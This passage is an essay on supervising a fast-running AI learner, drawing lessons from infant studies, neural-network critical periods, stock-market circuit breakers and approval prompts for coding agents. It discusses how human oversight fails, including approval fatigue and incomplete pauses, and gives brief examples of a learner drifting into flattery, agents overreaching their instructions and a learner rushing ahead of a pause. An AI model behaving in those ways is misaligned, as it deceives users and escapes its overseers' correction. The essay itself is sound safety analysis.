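Psychologists call a response contingent if it depends on what the baby has just done and follows it predictably. Parents usually respond within one or two seconds, according to research cited in Henning and Striano's *Early sensitivity to interpersonal timing*. Babies can detect that their own action caused the result only if the gap is no more than about three seconds.

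Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen reported the classic experiment in 1985. Babies aged 6 to 12 weeks and their mothers saw each other live over closed-circuit television. The babies became upset when the researchers then showed each of them a recording of its mother from the live session. Her face, voice and smiles were the same as before, but they were no longer responses to what the baby was doing.

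Critics objected that young babies may get fussier as a session goes on. Nadel, Carchon and colleagues (1999), in *Expectancies for social contingency in 2‐month‐olds*, tested this by adding a second live period after the replay, with no visible break between the live and replayed periods. During the replay, the ten two-month-olds smiled less, looked at their mothers less and frowned more. When the live picture returned, seven of the ten became more positive again, which growing fussiness cannot explain. Ten babies is a small sample, and later results at this age are mixed. Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe (2022), in *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, conclude that babies react to a replay by four months, and in some studies earlier.

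Henning and Striano changed only the timing of a four-minute video conversation between mother and baby, delaying the mother's picture and voice by one second for two of the minutes. The babies, aged three or six months, looked at their mothers 57.9% of the time when the video was live and 41.9% when it was delayed. They smiled and vocalised about as much in both conditions, so the delay reduced their attention without obviously upsetting them. In separate sessions, the mothers saw a delayed picture of the baby and did not change their behaviour, so the adult seems to tolerate bad timing better than the child does.

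The paper *Intersubjectivity* describes Edward Tronick's still-face procedure, in which a mother plays with her baby for two minutes, stops responding and keeps an expressionless face for two minutes, then plays again. Babies typically try to get her to respond by smiling, gesturing and making sounds. When this fails, they become distressed and turn away, and some remain hesitant for a while after she responds again.

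The effect appears in more than one culture. *Universality without uniformity* compared three-month-olds in the German city of Münster with Kichwa babies in rural Ecuador, using an experimenter as the unresponsive partner. Both groups looked at her much less during the still face, and the drop was larger in Ecuador, contrary to the researchers' prediction. But individual babies differ. *The association of maternal-infant interactive behavior, dyadic frontal alpha asymmetry*, which used a version of the procedure adapted for smartphones, found the expected change in positive emotion in 68% of babies and in negative emotion in 53%.

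A learner that waits at S = 1,000 gets something like both treatments. The caregiver's face is practically still for hours of the learner's own time. When the expression changes, the change is a response to something the learner did long ago, as the mother's smiles were in the replay. A paused learner gets neither, because it is not running while the caregiver is unresponsive.

### How much contact a learner needs

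These experiments last a few minutes and measure a baby's immediate reaction, so they do not show that late answers harm development. Parents also miss plenty of cues in ordinary family life. *The functional architecture of mother-infant communication* followed natural play through the first nine weeks and found that mothers responded contingently to only a minority of their babies' actions. How often mothers responded did not explain how the babies' social behaviour developed. Terrace and colleagues describe observations from the same period of life in which the kind of response mattered. Babies became more sociable when mothers mirrored their actions or responded to them with a smile or raised eyebrows.

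For some lessons, though, a live partner makes a clear difference. Terrace and colleagues describe an experiment in which mothers of nine-month-olds responded to their babbling with particular speech sounds. Babies who heard the sounds right after they babbled began to use the same patterns, while those who heard recordings out of step with their babbling did not. In another study, English-learning babies of the same age kept the ability to distinguish Mandarin sounds after twelve sessions with Mandarin speakers in person, but not after sessions with video or audio recordings of the same people.

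The screen itself is probably not the main obstacle. *In the Living Room and Across the Screen* reviews research in which babies playing peekaboo with their mothers smiled and looked as often over video chat as in person. Toddlers were more likely to join in and imitate when the person on the screen could respond to them than when they watched a recording.

This is some evidence against raising a learner entirely on recordings. Byrnes expects an AGI to learn a lot by watching people, and older children certainly do. But if a learner copied the human brain closely enough to learn speech as a baby does, hours of video might teach it less than a few conversations.

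The learner might also mind the silence, depending on its reward function. If a developer copied human social instincts into that function, as Byrnes proposes, an unresponsive face might distress the learner as much as it does a baby.

The three-second limit is less likely to carry over. Henning and Striano note that every learning system relies on assumptions about timing to work out which events belong together, and they suggest that infant research could help robots decide when to treat someone's behaviour as feedback. But a robot's program, unlike a baby's brain, can label each answer with the question it belongs to, so the robot can connect the two across any delay. The label would help with the tower of blocks, but it would not undo whatever the learner had concluded in the 16 hours before the answer came.

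### The Bucharest project

The best experiment on a long shortage of human contact is the Bucharest Early Intervention Project. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that researchers recruited 136 children, aged 6 to 31 months, from six institutions in Bucharest. They drew names from a hat to decide which children would go to foster families they had trained and which would stay in institutional care. They also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families. The review *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* reports that the institutions had one caregiver for every twelve children.

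*Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* reports that at 48 and 54 months, the foster children had made cognitive gains but still scored well below children raised in their own families. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* reports that when care improved, inhibited behaviour, such as not seeking comfort from anyone, decreased faster than disinhibited behaviour, such as going off with strangers. Some benefits lasted into adolescence. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found that the children assigned to foster care were less irritable at 16.

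The project's evidence that children have to leave an institution by a certain age is weaker than its evidence that foster care helps, although people often cite it as proof of both. *Early stress exposure* reports only a "suggestion" that early removal was especially important for cognitive recovery, and *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* links earlier placement to fewer disinhibited symptoms. The random draw determined whether a child moved, but not at what age. Children who moved at 10 months had spent less time in an institution than those who moved at 28 months, and may have differed from them in other ways. Either difference could explain better outcomes without a sensitive period.

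Children in the institutions lacked many things at once, including conversation, play, and one person who knew them well. The trial cannot separate the effects of these, so we can't tell from it how much slow answers contributed. It is still relevant to a fast learner that runs unattended, because the children also kept developing while nobody paid them enough attention. No study of children can show what a pause would do, because nobody can stop a child's development and then restart it.

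### Sensitive periods in artificial networks

Artificial networks can be stopped, and some have something like a sensitive period. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) took the idea for *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* from children born with cataracts. If surgeons remove a cataract too late, the eye may never see normally, because the brain did not learn to use it in time. A sensitive period whose effects are permanent is usually called a "critical period".

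The researchers trained a network to recognise objects in small photographs. For the first part of training, they blurred every photograph by shrinking it from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained the network on sharp photographs for 160 more epochs, or passes through the training data. The network recovered if the blur ended very early, but if the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error rate was up to three times as high as that of a network trained only on sharp photographs.

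In a second experiment the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, during the phase of fastest learning, and little or none when it began late.

Other kinds of bad experience had different effects:

- Turning the photographs upside down did no lasting harm.
- Scrambling the names of the objects did no lasting harm either.
- Replacing the photographs with random noise did some harm, but less than blur.

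The last result is surprising because noise contains no information about the objects. Achille and colleagues explain that a network trained on blurred photographs learns something false, that the world has no fine detail. This suggests that a misleading teacher could do more damage in an upbringing than no teacher.

To find out what had changed inside the network, they measured how much its predictions depended on its weights. For a small change in the weights, δw, the shift in the predictions is approximately

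shift = δw · F δw.

F is the Fisher information matrix. Its values are large for weights that the network relies on heavily, meaning that a small change to them alters its predictions a great deal. The total of these values rose steeply early in training, then fell as the network's performance levelled off. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. A network that had seen only blurred photographs came to rely on its upper layers, which handle the overall shape of a picture, and its middle layers remained underdeveloped. The network could still shift the work back to the middle layers if sharp photographs arrived early, but not if they arrived later.

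All of this depends on training, not on the date. A network that stops at epoch 20 is still at epoch 20 when it restarts, whether a minute or ten years have passed. A full pause therefore cannot use up a sensitive period unless developers have programmed the learning rate to fall with calendar time. Even in animals, age is not the only factor. Achille and colleagues cite research in which cats raised in darkness had a longer critical period for vision.

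A learner does use up a sensitive period when it runs without guidance. Suppose its sensitive period for social behaviour covers its first two years of learner time. At S = 1,000, those two years take 17.5 hours of real time. If the caregivers leave the learner running at 6 p.m. on Friday, the period ends at 11.30 on Saturday morning, before anyone returns to work. If they pause it, the whole period still remains on Monday.

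### Whether the damage is permanent

Later research confirms the effect but disputes how permanent it is. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in networks whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. These networks are simple enough to analyse mathematically, and the effect's presence in them makes it unlikely to come from a quirk of a particular design. The paper also shows that early training on one task can damage later learning of another, depending on how the tasks are related and how long the early training lasts.

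Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment and saw the same drop in accuracy. But the learning rate in this experiment falls by 3% every epoch. After 100 epochs it is below a twentieth of its starting value, so sharp photographs can then change the network only slowly. When Pawlak reset the learning rate to its starting value as the blur ended, most of the lasting damage disappeared.

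Achille and colleagues had concluded that a falling learning rate could not be the cause of the critical period, because they found one even at a fixed rate. Pawlak answers that a low fixed rate can also trap a network, and theirs was only 0.001. In Pawlak's tests, higher rates after the blur consistently led to better recovery. The network seems to have kept much of its capacity to learn, which the training schedule stopped it from using.

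Pawlak found that networks first trained on only 1,000 photographs, 2% of the total, ended up performing worse than networks first trained on heavily blurred ones if the learning rate was not reset. Resetting it removed this damage completely. A learner left alone with a few toys for a weekend at S = 1,000 might be in a similar position to the networks that started with few photographs.

A reset is a drastic step for a learner with years of experience, because larger updates can also overwrite what it learned well. Resetting also worked less well when Pawlak corrupted only some kinds of object. The network confused those objects with similar ones, but overall accuracy stayed high, so an average score would not reveal the problem. A learner might likewise do well on every general test despite having learned something badly wrong about one group of people.

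None of these networks learned anything about how to treat others, and nobody knows whether flaws in early moral lessons would last, like the effects of blurred pictures, or could be corrected later with ordinary teaching, like the effects of upside-down ones. If they would last, the early lessons need the most supervision. Until someone finds out, it makes sense to reserve the caregivers' time for the phase in which the learner changes fastest, and to pause the learner whenever they are away during that phase.

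### Raising software without people

Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* depicts both options. Its characters raise "digients", childlike programs that live in a virtual world and can borrow robot bodies. Ana, a former zookeeper, raises a digient called Jax over many years, at human speed.

At one point hackers are copying digients to torture them, so Ana suspends Jax in the middle of a sentence. When she restarts him in a robot body, he finishes the sentence and only then notices that he is somewhere else. The suspension has not affected his mind, but he is troubled that Ana suspended him after telling him she wouldn't, and he asks her why.

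Some researchers in the story instead run digients much faster than real time. They copy digients that can read and put them on private islands with books and educational software but no people. The digients keep up their school routine out of habit for a while, but then it falls apart, they lose their skills, and all the early groups go wild. Automatic rewards and artificial hardships keep some later groups from going wild, but none of them develops any technology. Derek, another owner, concludes that a mind needs other minds to cultivate it.

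A rival company breeds digients that need little companionship. They are obsessive and antisocial, and a few will happily study with tutoring software for weeks of subjective time. They beat Jax's kind at mathematics. But hardly anyone can bear to spend time with them, so they don't get even the small amount of human contact they need.

Near the end, Ana tries to interest a company in digients like Jax. The company wants his judgement and common sense without the years it took to raise him. Ana thinks this is impossible because "experience is algorithmically incompressible", meaning that no shorter process can produce the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world.

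Taken literally, this claim is about learner time, so it allows a fast childhood. A learner at S = 1,000 would go through all twenty years in about a week. But Jax's childhood is slow because much of his experience consists of dealing with people, who cannot speed up. Ana partly admits this when she tells the company that a large enough society of mature digients could raise the next generation at high speed without humans, though she is far from confident that it would produce the genius the company wants.

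Chiang decided what would happen on the islands, so the story is not evidence for either claim. The Bucharest and Mandarin studies partly support the idea that recordings and routine cannot replace people. Language models count against a strict version of that idea, because they have picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge from text that nobody wrote for them, in months rather than decades. Ana could reply that they read far more than any person could in a lifetime, so they went through a very large amount of experience quickly rather than compressing it.

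### Whose time counts morally

If a learner can suffer, developers also have to consider what waiting is like for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed that where the length of an experience matters morally, it should be measured in subjective time, which for a learner means learner time. They stated this principle without arguing for it. One of their examples is a four-year prison sentence for a digital mind. At S = 1,000, four years by the clock would be 4,000 years for the prisoner, while four subjective years would be over in a day and a half.

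On this principle, waiting while it runs adds a great deal to a learner's loneliness or boredom, but a pause of any length adds nothing. A caregiver's minute of thought lasts most of a day for the learner, and a night alone lasts most of a year. A developer who leaves the learner running overnight because stopping it seems cruel may therefore be choosing the crueler option. Slowing the learner reduces the harm in proportion to the slowdown.

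The intuition behind the principle is that a life goes well or badly from the point of view of whoever is living it. Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* sets out this reasoning and applies it to digital minds, for whom seconds of pain might be more like hours of pain for us. But it is hard to say what felt duration is. *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* argues that it cannot just be a belief about how much time has passed, and notes that some psychologists doubt whether experiments can tell the two apart. This is less of a problem when a developer compares one learner at two speeds than when they compare a learner with a human, because the learner goes through the same steps at both speeds.

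The principle also leaves out some of the harm a pause can do. A learner paused for twenty years feels no delay, but when it restarts, its caregiver has grown old and its friends have moved on. Jax sometimes wishes Ana would suspend him until a long wait is over, but on reflection he would rather stay awake and know what is happening. Derek warns that among digient owners, "Temporary becomes indefinite becomes permanent." Ana has never heard of anyone restarting a digient that had been suspended for more than six months. Because a paused learner cannot complain, somebody else has to be responsible for restarting it, preferably by a fixed date.

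## What trading halts show about automatic pauses

An exchange that halts trading normally announces when trading will resume. On 18 March 2020, for example, American stock exchanges stopped at 12:56:17 p.m. and announced a restart at 1:11:17 p.m. The rule that triggered the halt also set its length at 15 minutes, so nobody had to remember to restart the market. Exchanges have used such rules for decades, in markets where programs trade much faster than people can follow, so their successes and failures are useful to anyone planning to pause a fast learner.

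### Why exchanges halt trading

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and their advisers, a presidential task force concluded that chaos and system failures had in effect halted trading anyway, and that planning and coordinating halts in advance would be better. In 1988, American exchanges introduced their first *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move past a set limit.

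*Critical Market Crashes* gives the usual reasons for a trading halt, which are that brokers need time to reach their clients and get new instructions or more money, and that investors need time to think before they panic. Of the four clocks, a halt stops only the one for actions. Traders keep thinking, news keeps arriving, and people can often enter and cancel orders for when trading resumes. A halt is therefore closer to a gate that lets a learner keep thinking than to a full stop at a checkpoint.

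Markets also have a rough counterpart to throttling. IEX, an American stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) by sending them through a long coil of optical fibre. The delay lets the exchange update its prices before the fastest traders can exploit old ones. But a program can still send as many orders per second as before, whereas a throttled learner does everything more slowly. The delay is also far too short to help a person, who needs about half a second to react.

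In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim made a proposal that comes closer to synchronous gating. They argued that exchanges should replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held perhaps every tenth of a second. Each auction would match all the orders from that interval at a single price, so a trader would gain little by being a microsecond faster. The market would advance in separate steps, as a gated learner does, but the next auction would start on schedule whether or not anyone had looked at the last one.

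### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, in what became known as the Flash Crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, investigated it with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. In their joint report, they traced the slide to the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

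A fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Its sales target for each minute was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the target for the next was 4,500. Fast trading programs were soon passing contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster, although few new buyers had appeared.

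The end of the fall happened faster than a person can react. *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010) gave the regulators the timings recorded by CME Group, the futures exchange company he ran. At 2:45:28 p.m. in New York, the E-mini fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in half a second. The last six points took five milliseconds, as stop orders for about 400 contracts went through. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price drops to a certain level, so one sale can set off the next.

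CME's software then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds but kept accepting new orders. Trading resumed at a slightly higher price and rose another 40 points within three minutes. The CFTC explained that the software checks for stop orders that could set one another off and move the price too far. The software can therefore stop a chain of sales before it finishes.

Five seconds is too short for a broker to phone a client. Most of the new orders probably came from people and programs that were already watching. The pause seems to have worked by breaking a loop between automatic sellers, and it did not give people time to understand what was happening.

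Even that conclusion is uncertain. The price of a large fund that tracks the same index started to recover at about the same time, although share markets had no such pause. The fund's traders may have been following the E-mini, or something else may have ended both falls. Donohue also had an interest in showing that his company's safeguard had worked.

### Pauses that miss part of the market

Some individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had recovered. The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trading in a share whose price moved too fast, but other exchanges did not follow it. Donohue believed orders moved to places with fewer buyers. Less than two minutes after the New York exchange had slowed trading in shares of the consulting company Accenture, they traded for one cent. Procter & Gamble also fell further after the exchange acted. Donohue's third example, 3M, does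 not fit, because by his own timings it had reached its lowest price almost five minutes before the exchange acted.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule requiring every American exchange to observe five-minute pauses in trading individual shares. Donohue warned that the pauses could disrupt funds holding many shares, because exchanges might pause some of those shares while the fund continued to trade. Much the same thing happened on 24 August 2015, under a later version of the rule. Prices fell sharply at the opening, and SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded products.

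An exchange-traded fund should cost about as much as the shares it holds. With many of those shares paused or not yet trading, traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and some funds fell much further than their holdings. Trading in each affected security paused 2.7 times on average, so one five-minute pause was often not enough to settle its price. Meanwhile, the S&P 500 lost less than 6%, too little to trigger a market-wide halt.

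Even a market-wide halt may not stop everything at once. In the market-wide halts of March 2020, exchanges automatically stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. CME, a futures exchange, stopped the related futures by hand after its staff heard the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 futures and options contracts were traded in those gaps.

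A safeguard can fail almost completely if it doesn't cover every participant. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated a market of AI trading agents that received a fake headline. When every agent had to check the news against a second source, the headline had no effect on their trading. When this requirement didn't cover a random quarter of 800 agents, the market still crashed in at least 80% of the runs.

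A developer who trains several connected copies of a learner needs to stop all of them together. Otherwise the copies still running may keep changing the shared surroundings or pass on lessons that no supervisor has reviewed. The stop signal also has to reach every copy automatically, without anyone making a phone call, because at S = 1,000 a one-minute delay gives a copy another 16 hours and 40 minutes of experience.

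### Choosing the limit

American exchanges have changed their market-wide limits several times. The first two sets of rules in the table defined the limits in Dow points, and the percentages are those points as a share of the index at the time.

| Rules of | First limit | Second limit | Third limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (12%) | 400 points (19%) | None |
| January 1997 | 350 points (5.4%) | 550 points (8.5%) | None |
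| April 1998 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 2012 | 7% | 13% | 20% |

A fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as the index rises. By 27 October 1997, a 4.54% fall was enough to trigger the first halt under these rules. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and SEC staff found little evidence that buyers were running out. Selling continued after the 30-minute halt, and the second limit closed the market for the day.

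A limit on a learner's updates goes out of date in the same way when the learner's settings change.

The percentage limits of 1998 avoided this problem but did not stop trading during the Flash Crash. At its lowest, the Dow was about 9% below the previous day's close, and the first limit was 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that limit did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

Under the current rules, exchanges compare the S&P 500, updated every second, with its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes, and each threshold can trigger only one halt a day. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

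China set its limits much closer together. In January 2016, its stock exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in a leading index and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it closed less than half an hour after opening. The authorities then withdrew the rule. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

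The American trading halts of 1997 had already suggested why this design was risky. The Working Group reports a common view that the two limits were too close together, and that the prospect of the market closing for the day may have encouraged selling after the first halt. In China, traders returning from the first halt knew that if prices fell another two percentage points, they would be unable to sell until the next day.

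### The four halts of March 2020

The current American limits had their first real test during the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Day's low for the S&P 500 | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

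The third halt came one second after the market opened, before most shares in the index had completed their opening auctions. After each halt, every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the scheduled restart. The Working Group found that rapid changes in quoted prices soon subsided and concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

The group was made up of exchange representatives, with advisers from large financial firms. Its charts compare the four days with calmer ones, so they cannot show what would have happened on those four days without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a statistical comparison to address this problem and finds both drawbacks and benefits. Just after trading reopened, prices moved more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading also increased,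 with more purchases of the shares that had fallen most. According to Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020), the first two halts had produced no miraculous recovery but might have slowed the slide.

### The magnet effect

A limit may cause some of the selling it is meant to stop, because traders hurry to act before a halt and so push prices towards the limit faster. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994.

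Suppose an investor expects to lose 2% of an investment's value if a halt prevents a sale, but can sell at once by accepting a price 0.5% lower. Selling at once is the better choice if the chance of a halt exceeds 25%. The sale pushes the price closer to the limit, which makes a halt more likely. Another investor, who was willing to wait until the chance reached 30%, may now sell too.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. As the price approached the limit that triggers a halt, it became more volatile, trading increased sharply and the risk of a large fall grew. These effects made a halt more likely, and the researchers found support for these predictions in market data. According to MIT Sloan, Hui Chen's business school, the circuit breaker in the model also generally lowered share prices.

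Investors may also rush to sell because they fear that other investors will sell first. *Circuit breakers and market runs* shows that a halt could prevent this wasteful selling. But an exchange may be unable to tell these sales from sales by people who need the money, and a halt would stop both.

*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found that the evidence from real markets is divided. Some of the evidence for the magnet effect comes from China, where individual shares also had daily price limits. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of these shares that hit their upper limits during the collapse. Their prices were drawn to those limits more strongly when a market-wide halt became likely. On one measure, the pull became six times as strong when the index was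 within three percentage points of triggering one.

The American trading halts of 2020 suggest the opposite. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. As an association of exchanges, it has an interest in the result.

The Working Group also rejected the magnet effect, mainly because the S&P 500 continued to fall after each halt and stopped short of the next limit. But the first limit can halt trading only once a day, so the index's moves after a halt don't show whether that limit had attracted it beforehand. The group's one better example was 11 March, when the index fell 6.07%, close to the limit, and then stopped falling.

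Changing what triggers the halt may weaken the effect. In the mathematical model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by a certain level of volatility causes less harm of this kind than one triggered by a certain price. Changing the trigger helps less if the time of the halt is public. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026), which concerns bets on real-world events, notes that a halt "creates a known boundary". Traders may rush to trade before the halt, and inside knowledge of whether it will happen on time becomes valuable.

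### What traders do during a pause

The effect of pauses is hard to measure because exchanges stop trading when prices are already unstable. A share that has just been paused will probably be more volatile afterwards than one that has not, even if the pause helped. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, used the rules of the Tokyo Stock Exchange to avoid this problem.

The Tokyo Stock Exchange pauses trading in a share if the next trade would take its price too far from the last one. It sets the limit in yen and applies the same limit to a range of share prices. For example, if the limit is 30 yen, a share that costs 1,000 yen has to move by 3% to trigger a pause, while one that costs 1,400 yen has to move by only 2.1%. Two otherwise similar shares can therefore have different chances of being paused after the same news. Kasahara and Yamada used these differences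 to separate the effect of a pause from the effect of the news.

The study covered the 500 most valuable companies on the exchange each year from 2014 to 2021. A pause reduced volatility afterwards and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Records of individual orders show that this happened because, during a pause, some traders placed orders against the price movement, at prices attractive enough to push the price back.

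For example, at 9 a.m. on 13 March 2020, the waiting orders for Toyota's shares would have produced a price of 5,850 yen, well below the permitted range. The exchange kept accepting orders and widened the range every three minutes. By 9:09 new buyers had raised the price to 5,926 yen, and trading began.

An earlier study of Nasdaq, an American exchange, found that prices became more accurate during a pause but more volatile afterwards. Kasahara and Yamada suspect that the market had changed in other ways between the periods the study compared. The rules also differ, since American pauses last five minutes, while a Tokyo pause can end as soon as new orders bring the price back within range. Tokyo's pauses have a median length of three minutes and last longer when buy and sell orders are further out of balance. Reviews of a learner could likewise take longer after a strange day than after an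 ordinary one.

Kasahara and Yamada found smaller benefits for highly volatile shares that had recently fallen, particularly when the whole market was falling. South Korea had several such days in 2026. Its exchange halts trading for 20 minutes if its main index, the KOSPI, stays down more than 8% for over a minute, then holds a ten-minute single-price auction. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reported such a halt on 28 July.

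The KOSPI fell by more than 8% again the next day, amid doubts about heavy spending on AI. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) counted the resulting halt as the eighth of the year. On 15 October, the exchange halted both the KOSPI and the smaller KOSDAQ, according to Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026). A halt cannot remove investors' reasons for selling, so another halt may follow as soon as trading resumes.

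### Applying this to a learner

In Tokyo, and probably in the Flash Crash, a pause helped because someone placed new orders before trading resumed. A frozen learner has no equivalent of these traders. Suppose a faulty reward model rewards flattery, so the learner flatters people more and more. A five-second pause would change nothing, because the learner would return to the same reward model. A supervisor has to use the pause to find and correct the fault, so a gate should open when the supervisor has responded, not when a timer runs out.

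Markets also have more to help them recover from mistakes. If a sound company's shares suddenly cost one cent, many people can profit by buying them, which pushes the price back up. Nobody outside the project has a similar incentive to notice when a learner becomes slightly less honest, or any way to correct it.

An exchange can detect a crash from the price, but no single number shows how far a learner's values have moved. Even if one did, a limit on sudden movement would not catch slow drift. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that large losses can result from several bad days in a row. The S&P 500 could fall 6% a day for six days, losing 31%, without triggering a halt, because the exchanges measure each fall from the previous day's close. A limit on a learner's behaviour avoids this problem if it measures change from the learner's last approved version.

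A developer can stop a learner from thinking during a pause, whereas an exchange can't stop traders from planning during a halt. The magnet effect should also be easier to avoid. Traders rush when they see a halt coming because they expect to lose money if it starts before they have traded. A learner that freezes together with its simulated world loses nothing, so it has no reason to rush. If it has real-world deadlines, it may try to finish something before a pause, so supervisors should vary the timing of pauses.

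The SEC can halt trading on every American exchange at once, but an AI developer can pause only its own learners, and its rivals' learners may keep running.

The trigger for an automatic pause has to be simple and fast. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recommends putting it in ordinary rule-based code outside the language model that makes the trading decisions. It also finds that a trading agent that reaches its loss limit should stop trading instead of selling what it holds, since forced sales by many agents would deepen the fall in prices. Likewise, an automatic safeguard should freeze the learner and leave any correction to a supervisor, because an automatic correction would be another unreviewed change.

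A sensitive trigger will sometimes stop the learner unnecessarily. In the simulation, a trigger set at three standard deviations halted a group of 400 agents an average of 0.6 times per calm hour. Raising it to five reduced false halts to 0.2 an hour but gave less protection. With agents based on a different language model, the same settings produced 2.4 and 1.5 false halts an hour. Developers would therefore have to set the trigger separately for each new learner, and probably again as it developed.

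They would also need to practise. American exchanges and their data services test the market-wide halt four times a year, but some firms were still unsure how to handle their orders during the first halt of March 2020. Shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt, partly because everyone had been through three others in the previous nine days. A developer could rehearse pauses and restarts in a simulation before the learner's childhood begins, including what to do if one copy fails to stop.

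## What approval gates show about human review

Unlike a trading halt, an *approval gate* stays closed until a person consents. Software companies already require approval before some AI agents act, and often before a new version of a model replaces the old one.

### Agents that ask before acting

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97%.

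Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them, and a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

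This loss of attention when people have to approve one thing after another is called approval fatigue. The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since they were not working on their own projects. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also published the figures while promoting an automatic replacement for the requests. Still, the 13.6% catch rate is so low that even if it is a large underestimate, the reviewing was not good.

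Many people turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

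A supervisor at a learner's gate would have longer to think. At S = 1,000, with a ten-minute review after each day of learner time, an eight-hour shift contains about 42 reviews. But nearly all of them would be uneventful, so the supervisor's attention may fade too. The earlier example of an eighteen-year childhood assumed that supervisors would miss one harmful day in ten, or about seven of 66. If they caught only 13.6%, they would miss about 57.

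### Asking about fewer things

One remedy is to ask the user only about consequential steps. Claude Code's newer "auto mode" lets the agent read files freely and edit those inside the project, where the user can review the changes afterwards. A second AI model must approve riskier actions, such as running most commands or contacting outside services.

People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual actions. This may simply be because plans give people more to disagree with. But a plan also describes the work in terms of what the user wants, which is easier to judge than a line of code.

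However, asking people for approval less often doesn't guarantee that they review more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action individually. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

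The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the group that used them blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. The two designs differed in several ways, so Yan does not attribute the result to any one feature. The result does show that people can receive fewer requests, about matters they chose themselves, and still approve too much.

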